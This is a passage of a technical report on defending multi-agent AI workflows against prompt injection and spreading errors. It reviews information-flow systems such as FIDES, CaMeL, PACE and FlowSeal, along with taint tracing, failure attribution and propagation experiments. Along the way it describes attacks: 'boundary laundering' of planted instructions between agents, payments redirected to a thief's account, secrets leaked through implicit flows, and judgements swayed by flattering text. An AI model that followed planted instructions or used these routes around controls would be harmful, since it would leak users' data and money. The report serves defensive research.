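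Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks these labels. Under the strictest integrity policy, a consequential action goes ahead only if both the decision to call the tool and all its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, a message goes out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents.

FIDES keeps the conversation trusted by hiding untrusted results from the planner. When a tool returns a result with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the system stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

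Because the call and its arguments have separate labels, a policy can also restrict some arguments more than others. It might require that a message's recipient come from trusted data but allow the body to be untrusted. In the wholesaler's case, the order could then quote a product description from the web page, but the policy would block a payment to an account number from the same page.

When a task depends on what the hidden text says, the planner can ask the isolated model a question. The answer goes into a new variable that carries the labels of everything the model read. If the planner opens that variable, the conversation takes on its label. FIDES also ranks answers by how much information they can carry: yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. An attacker can control one bit through a yes-or-no answer and three bits through a choice among eight options. A policy can accept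 these short answers and refuse free text, which is declassification based on the answer's format. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they benchmarked.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planner write the whole plan before any tool returns data. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the wholesaler, the program might be:

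```
page = read_page(supplier_url)
account = isolated_model("Find the account number", page)
pay(account, deposit)
```

The order of the steps is the program's control flow, and the values passing through them are its data flow. Text hidden on the page can change the value of `account`, but it cannot add a fourth line that emails the customer list to a stranger. If the program contains an `if` statement, the page may influence which branch runs, but the planner wrote all the branches.

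In the wholesaler's example, the thief can succeed by changing the value in `account`, without adding a fourth line to the program. To prevent this, CaMeL also tracks data by attaching labels to values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, says these labels record where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, checks the labels against a policy at each tool call. Without a policy on payments, the program above would run as planned and pay the thief.

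### Handing work to another agent

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested several CaMeL agents working together and found that the protection does not hold.

In their demonstration, an orchestrator asked a database agent for the details of job applicants, had the isolated model summarise them, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three agents ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. This did not change the orchestrator's plan, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted text and wrote an extra email into its program. Peters-Gill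 and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The wholesaler's Writer would have the same weakness if the Analyst's summary reached it as part of its instructions.

They also prove that the flaw is general in hierarchies where one agent calls another as a tool. If any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to put that data into an instruction for another agent, whose plan then depends on it. The proof assumes that users can ask agents to combine their tools in this way, which most useful agents allow.

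The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and values, which the planner can pass on by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

To test it, the team divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

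| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5's perfect score without a defence doesn't show that it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

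These runs also had no data policies turned on. The zeros in the last column are therefore good evidence that planted text could not add steps to a plan, but much weaker evidence that the system would keep a false account number, correctly labelled as data, out of a payment the user did ask for.

### Rerunning the model without the suspect data

Hiding text avoids the need to determine what influenced an answer. Another approach tries to measure that influence by running the model with an input and again without it, then comparing the outputs. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this multi-execution in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. If the Writer drafts the same purchase order without the web page, the page probably had no effect on it.

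With n inputs in the context, leaving each out once takes n extra runs, and testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. The method can also miss an input's influence. If the web page and a saved copy of it both give the thief's account number, removing only one of them changes nothing, so each looks harmless. And because models choose words partly at random, two runs can differ even when the missing input had no influence.

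Costa and colleagues describe a version, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues in 2024, that avoids some of these problems. It looks for a smaller set of inputs that yields a similar answer, then generates the answer again from that set alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those inputs, because the model received no others. The discarded inputs can still have some influence on the answer, since the choice of which inputs to keep depended on all of them. Kim and colleagues judge that the overhead of repeated runs makes such methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

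### Letting some tainted actions through

Even a correct taint label is little help in judging whether an action is harmful, because most of what a purchasing workflow does is legitimately based on outside information. Two systems from 2026 therefore also check the action itself.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call immediately before it runs. It builds a graph that links data to the call's arguments, the arguments to the operation, and the operation to its effect. If untrusted or protected data can reach an unsafe effect, the system must cut the path by removing either the link from the operation to the effect, which blocks the call, or every argument link that such data can reach. Arguments can rarely be removed from a call safely, so in practice the system nearly always blocks the call.

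The path check over-tainted on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks in changing environments, where it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%).

PACE's second check compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. The system derives permissions from the user's authenticated request alone, with limits on the operation, target, arguments, budget and duration. Text from a web page cannot widen these permissions. A request to pay a deposit to the account on file would not authorise a payment to a new account, however the new account number got into the order. In the version Li and colleagues tested, a call that passes this check can go ahead even if the path check would have blocked it.

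In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found in tests that outsiders could get agents to reveal private records by making the disclosure look like routine work, without injecting any instructions. Their system, FlowSeal, labels the records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It lets messages through to people the owner has approved and blocks messages to known bad accounts. For anyone else, an isolated model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". The outsider cannot talk to this model, which receives only the records and the proposed text.

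With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, an attack based on shared documents leaked 52.2% of sensitive items when the defence was a set of detailed consent rules in the agent's prompt, and 0.5% under FlowSeal. Across all the attacks tested, leakage under FlowSeal was at most 3.3%.

### What the theorems cover

Each of these designs comes with a different guarantee, and CaMeL's original version has no comparable theorem at all.

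Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It holds if, whenever two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets, applying the same sequence of tool calls to both leaves everything public identical. The guarantee blocks direct copying of secrets, but because it treats the sequence of calls as fixed, it doesn't cover implicit flows, in which the choice of calls leaks information. For example, if an agent emails the warehouse only when a secret figure is high, the email reveals something about the figure even if its text is the same every time.

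Noninterference is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also rules out implicit flows. It requires that changing a secret not change anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because it would bar most public actions after the agent had read anything secret. TaintDroid, an older taint tracker for phones, also uses explicit secrecy as its standard. The proof by Costa and colleagues assumes that the model is deterministic, which deployed models generally aren't.

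CaMeL does try to track conditions, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich", then uses an intermediate step to clear it if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. The program can then reveal that the balance is high by sending an email that depends on the flag. CaMeL also doesn't track the loop in which it retries failed programs, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a secret one bit at a time.

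Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels from its inputs to its outputs. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. If two runs differ only in inputs that an observer is not allowed to learn about, the observer sees each possible result with the same probability in both runs. The guarantee does not cover what the observer could learn from whether the program finishes. Removing a label requires an explicit command that a reviewer can find. The theorems also cover the interpreter that calls the model, and were checked in the proof assistant Lean. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

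The theorems for PACE are more conditional. They show that an untrusted or protected source cannot reach an unsafe effect if the graph includes every link in the path, all the labels are complete, and the system makes the cut in time. Li and colleagues cannot show that the graph is complete when a model has rewritten text without a record of its origin. This is a serious omission for workflows in which agents summarise one another's output. The path guarantee also doesn't fully apply to the version they tested, because restoring a blocked call reopens the path.

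Under FlowSeal's theorem, no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". This is useful because it narrows the possible failures to one component. But the checker is a language model, and the theorem gives no bound on how often it errs. Dai and colleagues' SafeFlow has a similar limit, because its fixed rules work on a graph that language models help to build.

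All these guarantees depend on correct labels and on tools that work as described. If a clerk types the wrong account number into the vendor file, the number is still labeled "trusted" and no tracker will stop it. Tools from strangers are a growing problem. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents, in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

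### Data that sways a judgement

Qu and colleagues also describe a kind of influence that needs no hidden instruction. An agent reviewing a scientific paper may give it a better score because the paper claims that leading experts regard it as the best in its field. The agent makes no forbidden tool call in doing so.

They propose a condition that would exclude this. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added material that has no bearing on the right answer. Judgement integrity requires

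J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where ⊕ means that the attacker has added δ to the data. In other words, boasting must not change the score.

None of the control-flow and data-flow defences they examined, CaMeL included, enforces this condition. It's hard to see how label tracing could. The agent has to read the paper to judge it, so the paper must influence the result, and a label cannot distinguish proper influence from improper. If the wholesaler asks its agents to choose between two approved suppliers, flattering text on one supplier's page could determine their choice even if every label and policy worked as intended.

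The benchmarks largely leave such cases out. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, they discounted those that changed only the wording of a text without altering the agent's actions or leaking secrets. That is reasonable for a test of security policies, but in a chain of agents, an error can spread through a changed summary.

### Lost tasks as false trips

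A policy that blocks a harmless task has the same effect as a circuit breaker that trips falsely. Costa and colleagues' results let us separate the tasks lost to such blocks from those lost because models have difficulty working with hidden data. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
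| Plain, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, hiding data in variables cost 23.7 percentage points before any policy blocked anything. GPT-4o confused the names of variables or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. The policy checks cost a further 10.6 points. (Travel is the exception for the plain agent because the policy lets many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks.)

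The checks stopped the attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 real successes against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES when the checks were off, and none against either when they were on.

Hiding data reduces task completion less with better models. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the loss fell to 6.3 points. The losses from the checks are harder to reduce. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A stronger model cannot fix this, because a genuine bill and a forged one have the same label.

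The experimenters marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator who doesn't know where the next attack will come from would have to distrust more fields, and would probably see fewer tasks completed.

CaMeL shows a similar pattern. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates professional work to four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The stricter messages of multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest pair. Once an operator has accepted the losses from fixed plans, protecting the handovers therefore reduces completion only slightly further.

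Data policies would add to that. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

Li and colleagues reran older defences on 2026 models. For AgentDojo, the table shows the attacker's success rate under the most effective group of attacks, and then the share of tasks completed.

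| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% / 63% | 0.3% / 35% | 0% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 76% | 28% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100% / 74% | 36% / 57% | 8% / 72% |

CaMeL's attack figures here are hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured. The attacks and models differ, and Li and colleagues tested their own adaptation of CaMeL, a rival to their system. Their results for FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, are a reason for caution. Attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence on all three models, probably because the adaptation fit the benchmark poorly.

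On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed between 0% and 4% of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63% to 75%. CaMeL writes its plan in advance, which is of little use when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Much of PACE's usefulness comes from overruling the taint check. Li and colleagues tested its parts separately on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. Undefended agents completed 76.8% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time. The path check, which traces taint, stopped every attack on its own but left only 13.6% of tasks completed. The effects check, which tests actions against what the user had authorised, also stopped every attack on its own, and agents still completed 64.6% of tasks. Tracing taint therefore added no measurable security on these cases. The full system reduced task completion more on a subset of AgentDyn, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

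Li and colleagues also let an automated attacker adapt to the defence on 30 targets outside the user's authority. The attacker succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE. With so few targets and a single model, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11% against PACE.

### Delays and requests for approval

FlowSeal's effect on task completion depends almost entirely on its checker, because the labels alone are not enough to distinguish harmless messages from harmful ones. With the checker, agents completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% completed under the best prompt-based defence. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, completion fell to zero. A rule that allowed every such message raised completion to 79.4% but leaked 24.9% of sensitive items.

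The system made 57 model calls per run instead of 47, and the measured time rose 37%, from 5.4 to 7.5 seconds. Part of the delay came from agents rewording blocked messages and trying again. FIDES also needs extra model calls whenever its planner queries the isolated model, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make it faster.

Shim and colleagues also tested requests that the owner of the records was willing to approve. Agents under FlowSeal shared the records in only 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61% to 87% under the prompt-based defences. FlowSeal's agents often never asked for consent, so the owner had no chance to give it. They asked 0.71 times per run, while the others asked about once.

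An operator could instead ask a staff member about each blocked action. In the banking tasks, FIDES's checks lowered the completion rate by 12.5 percentage points. At one question per lost task, 1,000 harmless runs would produce about 125 questions. Kim and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent prompts and may approve risky actions without looking. Staff could approve the one forged bill this way, since it would look much like the others.

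## Tracing influence by inference, and how often it is right

Strict label tracing marks too much because it assumes that everything in a model's context influenced its output. A tracer can instead estimate which inputs mattered and leave the rest unmarked. This frees sound work that strict tracing would hold, but the estimate can miss a real link between an input and an action or include a false one.

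### From copied text to changed decisions

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, makes such estimates from the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of the run's tool calls and memory operations, with edges that show how source material moved between them. For each sink, such as the wholesaler's payment, it finds the sources with a path to that sink. It then runs a series of checks on each of these sources, starting with the check that takes the least computation.

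The first check finds exact copies. During the run, NeuroTaint appends a random code to whatever a source returns. If the code turns up in the payment request, text from that source must have travelled there. The second check finds partial copies by measuring the longest sequence that the two texts share, relative to the shorter text:

overlap = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|)

An overlap of 0.15 or more counts as a link. The threshold is low because tool call arguments are often short.

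The third check looks for reworded text by comparing meaning. It converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings, and reports a link if their cosine similarity reaches 0.60. One hidden sentence barely changes the embedding of a long page, so a fourth check splits the page into small pieces and compares each piece with the sink.

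Sometimes a source changes a decision without leaving any text to compare. Suppose the supplier's page falsely states that a rival has gone bankrupt, and the Executor cancels the wholesaler's order with that rival. The cancellation might contain only an order number from the wholesaler's own records. In such cases NeuroTaint replaces the page with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports a link.

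The judging model only predicts what the agent would have done, so its errors add to the uncertainty. The check also removes one source at a time, so it can miss a claim that two sources share, as can rerunning an agent without one input.

NeuroTaint follows data through memory by storing the labels next to the saved content and writing the whole graph to disk when a session ends. When a later session retrieves the content, it also retrieves the labels, and the checks run at the next sink. If next week's run pays the thief because of the Analyst's file of supplier notes, the trace can still lead back to the web page.

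These checks happen after the run, so the agent never waits for them, and they can use the complete record, including the model's written reasoning. But the money is already gone by the time NeuroTaint reports the payment.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labelled flows from source to sink, so they built one. TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, a source and a sink are both present but nothing should flow between them. The team ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and took the majority verdict.

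NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows (93.5% recall) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios (an 8% false-positive rate), giving a precision of 92.1%. The table also shows results for a baseline modelled on FIDES, the system that hides untrusted data from the planner.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
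| Reworded or delayed text | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Small fragment of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Harmless, same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Harmless, content the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other harmless scenarios | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint flagged every harmless scenario in which the output only shared a topic with the source. TaintBench has only 14 of these scenarios, but they would be common in a purchasing workflow. An order drafted entirely from the vendor file would resemble the supplier's web page because both describe the same products. The wholesaler should therefore expect a false-positive rate well above 8%.

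The settings also favoured NeuroTaint. The team raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what it calls safe controls, which makes false alarms rarer. An operator couldn't do this without knowing in advance which runs were harmless.

Most of the flows that NeuroTaint missed involved text that agents had reworded several times. It found 35 of the 42 flows of this kind. Text that passes from Researcher to Analyst to Writer is reworded in this way.

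With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 54.7%. Much of this drop probably comes from how TaintBench labels scenarios rather than from tracing errors. It labels each scenario by what should happen, so if a stronger model ignores the planted instruction, the scenario still counts as a missed flow.

Cai and colleagues also tried a second stage, in which a language model reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and decided which actions to block. Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows. GPT-4.1-mini also removed all the false alarms, along with 61 real flows.

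The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each query about whether a source had changed a decision used an average of 457 tokens. This overhead is unlikely to stop anyone from using NeuroTaint.

### A blocker scored as a detector

Cai and colleagues reduced FIDES to a rule that treats a known path from source to sink as evidence of a flow. This baseline had a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 54.0%, about what coin tosses would achieve on a benchmark split evenly between real and harmless flows. These figures are weak evidence of how well FIDES itself works, because the baseline left out its variables, isolated model and live policy checks.

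On four of the 20 frameworks, the baseline flagged none of the 80 scenarios, which suggests that the adaptation did not fit them. On the other 16, it flagged 68% of the real flows and 66% of the harmless scenarios. The existence of a path was therefore almost no evidence that content had moved along it.

TaintBench also counts a deliberately cautious block as a false positive if no tainted content reached the sink. FIDES makes such blocks by design, because it is supposed to stop an untrusted page from influencing a consequential action whether or not the page is malicious. The baseline missed 23 of the 40 flows that influenced a decision, but a tracker that labels the entire context should catch such flows within a session.

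Cai and colleagues also ran both tools on two older benchmarks, which label actions as safe or unsafe instead of labelling flows. The two tools scored almost the same. On ToolEmu, for example, both had a precision of 62.3% and a recall of 97.4%. NeuroTaint's large lead therefore appears only on the benchmark built to test what it was designed for. It is promising for investigating incidents, but a wholesaler would still need something like FIDES to block a payment.

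### Hiding whatever the next step does not need

Inference can also help during a run. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates before each step which parts of the conversation the agent needs. It joins the labels of those parts, then hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The agent produces its next tool call from what remains, and the call inherits the joined label. If the policy forbids a call with that label, RTBAS asks the user for confirmation.

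This addresses the wholesaler's problem of stock counts and a tainted order sharing one conversation. Before a stock update, RTBAS can decide that only the counts matter and hide the order. The update then stays clean. If it wrongly decides that the order matters too, the update needs approval. If it hides something the agent needed, the task may fail. Neither mistake lets hidden text slip into an action under a trusted label, so errors in the estimate mostly cost completed tasks, not security. (Hostile text can still affect the choice of what to hide, because the part of RTBAS that makes the choice reads the full conversation.)

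Zhong and colleagues tested two ways to make the estimate. In the first, a judging model reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and lists those that matter for the next step. The second uses attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh earlier words when producing the next one. For each region, RTBAS calculates attention scores that approximate how much harder the output would be to predict without particular words. A small neural network then predicts whether the output depended on that region.

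Operators can't usually see the attention inside a commercial model, so a small open model processes the same text in its place. The resulting scores separate related from unrelated text imperfectly. In one test, between 74% and 86% of unrelated pairs of text scored below 0.2 on a scale up to 1, but 14% of the pairs with a real dependency also scored below 0.2 when GPT-4o had produced the tool calls, and 44% did when Claude had. The trained network was right 81% of the time on test data.

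On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One attack bypassed the labels because the planted instruction was in text attributed to the user, which counted as trusted. Without an attack, agents completed 10% fewer tasks with the judging model and 7.4% fewer with attention. Completion fell much further on the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on untrusted websites, to 22% with the judging model and 33% with attention. The experimenters skipped every call that would have needed approval, so a user who approved the legitimate ones would lose fewer tasks.

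The team also wrote 37 cases to test whether RTBAS asks for approval when private data is about to leave the system.

| Method | Needless requests (of 37) | Missing requests (of 37) | Exact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 11 | 0 | 57% |
| Judging model | 3 | 4 | 70% |
| Attention | 6 | 4 | 57% |

The last column gives the share of tool calls for which the method identified exactly the categories of private data involved. Attention did no better on this measure than assuming every call used all of them, but it did reduce needless requests. With only 37 cases, the two estimates can't be ranked with confidence.

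### Which agent failed, and at which step

NeuroTaint and RTBAS both start from known sources. When a workflow fails and nobody knows where the problem began, an operator has to work backwards from the failed result, which researchers call failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and published the first benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A "decisive error" is an agent's action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and the right answer is the earliest such action. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is run τ with agent i's action at step t corrected, the target is the smallest t for which

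Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, so even a perfect method's results might differ from some of the labels.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in different ways. When it read the whole log at once, it identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average. When it read the log step by step, it identified the decisive step in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

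*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best 2026 results found for this report on identifying the step that caused a failure. One model turns the log into a graph of who passed what to whom, and a second starts from a suspicious step and follows the graph backwards. The second model moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the later output contains the supposedly inherited error. The table shows results without access to the correct answer. "Generated teams" are systems that an algorithm assembled for each question, and Magentic-One is a hand-built system of five agents.

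| Method | Generated teams: agent / step | Magentic-One: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always the first or last step) | – / 16% | – / 12% |
| GPT-4o, best reading method for each score (2025) | 51% / 17% | 53% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 67% / 46% | 50% / 22% |
| CHIEF, a rival graph method | 69% / 46% | 72% / 29% |
| Adaptive influence graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 71% / 55% | 64% / 29% |

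The rules in the first row come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which compared published methods with rules that ignore the content of the log. On Magentic-One, always naming the last step would have beaten GPT-4o's score of 9% in the original 2025 tests.

Much of the progress since then comes from better models, and the graph adds about nine percentage points for the generated teams. Bakish and colleagues report that 84% of their answers for those teams fall within three steps of the correct step. But these logs have at most ten steps, so a guess near the middle would be within three steps of seven of them. Operators of long workflows should expect results closer to those for Magentic-One, where the best methods found the decisive step in 17 of 58 runs.

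Accuracy seems to be much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), methods get nearly all of its single-agent runs right. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark's 12,326 runs, each made by planting one error in a successful run and kept only if the run then failed.

Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that part of this success comes from clues left when the errors were planted. In runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors without comparing any step with the others. In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

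Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11%). In most of the others, the agent had given up when it could still have succeeded. The share of failed runs with a decisive step ranged from 2% for a retail shop to 87% in a separate telecoms benchmark. An operator whose agents mostly give up has little contaminated work to quarantine and needs to find out why they stop.

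Attribution is more reliable across many runs than for a single run. In the 2025 experiments, every method identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures, even though each was wrong about most individual steps. That could help the wholesaler decide which agent most needs a breaker.

### Missed links and invented links

Suppose a week's run leaves 100 items in the wholesaler's files, and five of them, including the file of supplier notes, carry the thief's account number. A tracer with NeuroTaint's TaintBench rates would have a 93.5% chance of finding each bad item and an 8% chance of wrongly flagging each of the 95 sound ones.

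On average, the quarantine would hold about 12 items, and nearly eight of them would be sound. If misses were independent, there would be a 29% chance that at least one bad item stayed in use. These figures are rough because the rates apply to flows from source to sink, not to every item in between. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain.

Missing a link can do much more harm than inventing one. If an employee needs five minutes to check a held item, clearing the eight sound ones takes about 40 minutes, and some orders may go out late. If the tracer misses the file of supplier notes, next week's Analyst reads the false number again, and the thief gets a second chance at a payment. It therefore makes sense to accept more invented links for anything that later runs will read. NeuroTaint's default settings, however, are stricter for text retrieved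 from memory, requiring a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.60.

Blaming a step that is too late in the workflow also does more harm than blaming one that is too early. If the operator blames the Writer for an error the Researcher introduced, rerunning the Writer on the same faulty summary produces the same wrong account number. If the operator blames the Researcher when the Writer merely mistyped a digit, the rerun repeats two sound steps but still fixes the order. When the evidence is unclear, the operator should restart from the earlier suspect, provided that the repeated steps have no outside effects.

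A range of possibly faulty steps may be more useful than a single step. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method called conformal attribution, which returns a calibrated region of the log where the error probably lies. An operator could hold that whole region while checking it.

### What can run during a freeze

A freeze must take effect before the next irreversible action. RTBAS can be used for this because it makes its estimate before each tool call, but it roughly doubles the waiting time. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the average run took 4.4 seconds without RTBAS, 8.7 with attention and 9.7 with the judging model. That delay hardly matters for a purchase order.

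NeuroTaint's text comparisons are probably fast enough to run before a payment as well, but Cai and colleagues tested the system only as an audit. Its check on decisions would add a language model call for each suspected source.

Attribution methods mostly serve repair, because they start from a run that has already failed. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that, for this reason, Who&When Pro doesn't test live prediction under a limit on false alarms. The influence graphs also need several rounds of model calls to build and read. RecordRoute also starts from a failed run, but it trains a program to rank the run's records instead of generating text, which should take less compute.

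AFTraj, a benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, comes closer to a live test. After each new step, a method must decide whether the run has gone wrong yet, and its first alarm counts as correct only if it identifies the right step. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50.3% of 163 failed runs. The best method, a simple classifier that reads the internal state of a small language model, succeeded in 62.0%.

The classifier found 78% of planted errors but only 31% of the errors that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. Since all 163 runs had failed, these figures don't show how often either would interrupt a successful run.

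Some monitors are much faster but do no tracing. Naagarajan and Streif built one that scores a run in about a millisecond by comparing the agent's internal state with its state in past successful runs. An operator can use it to spot runs that look odd, but not to decide which data to hold. In a live freeze, the wholesaler would still have to rely on recorded labels and channels to decide what to stop, and could then use NeuroTaint to choose which held items to check first.

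## Experiments on stopping errors between agents

Tracing and halting can each work well on a recorded log but fail in a running workflow, where agents reword what they read and an alert may come too late. Zhan and colleagues tested the two together in Airlock, but they used scripted workers and supplied the alert themselves. In March 2026, Xie and colleagues published experiments under more realistic conditions, in which the agents were language models and the defence had to find the false claim on its own before it could trace or stop it.

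### One outdated notice in six frameworks

To see how errors spread without a defence, the team built workflows of three or four agents in six widely used frameworks. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work in a chain. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a manager hands out tasks and collects the results, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read one shared conversation. The team gave the first agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it did not count as infected.

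In five of the six frameworks, the notice infected every agent by the end of every run. In LangChain, it infected 89.2% of agents on average. It moved down the chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers once a manager had adopted it, and spread through the shared conversations within three messages. Some teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but these did not reliably stop it.

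This is close to a worst case, because a model should normally rely on its own instructions. In a second experiment, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message. When the message stated the claim plainly, it rarely reached the final result, except on mathematics problems in MetaGPT, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the message presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85% to 100% of final results in every framework but CrewAI. When the message presented it as an urgent security fix, it corrupted 77% to 100%.

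CrewAI's rates were between 32% and 52%. LangGraph also has a manager and workers, but its rates were close to 100%, so the layout alone cannot explain the difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that how each framework coordinates agents and routes their messages also matters.

### Where the error enters, and when someone corrects it

In both frameworks with a manager, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error planted in the manager infected the whole team. An error planted in a worker led to an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread to other workers only if the manager repeated it. An operator who can check only one agent's outgoing messages should choose the manager's.

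Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. By message 2, the workflow had already produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, rising to 2.9 by message 4 and 3.9 by message 6. They interpret this as "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction as later work builds on the error. But the measure counts only contamination from before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately. It shows that a late breaker leaves more to repair, but doesn't establish whether agents become harder to persuade.

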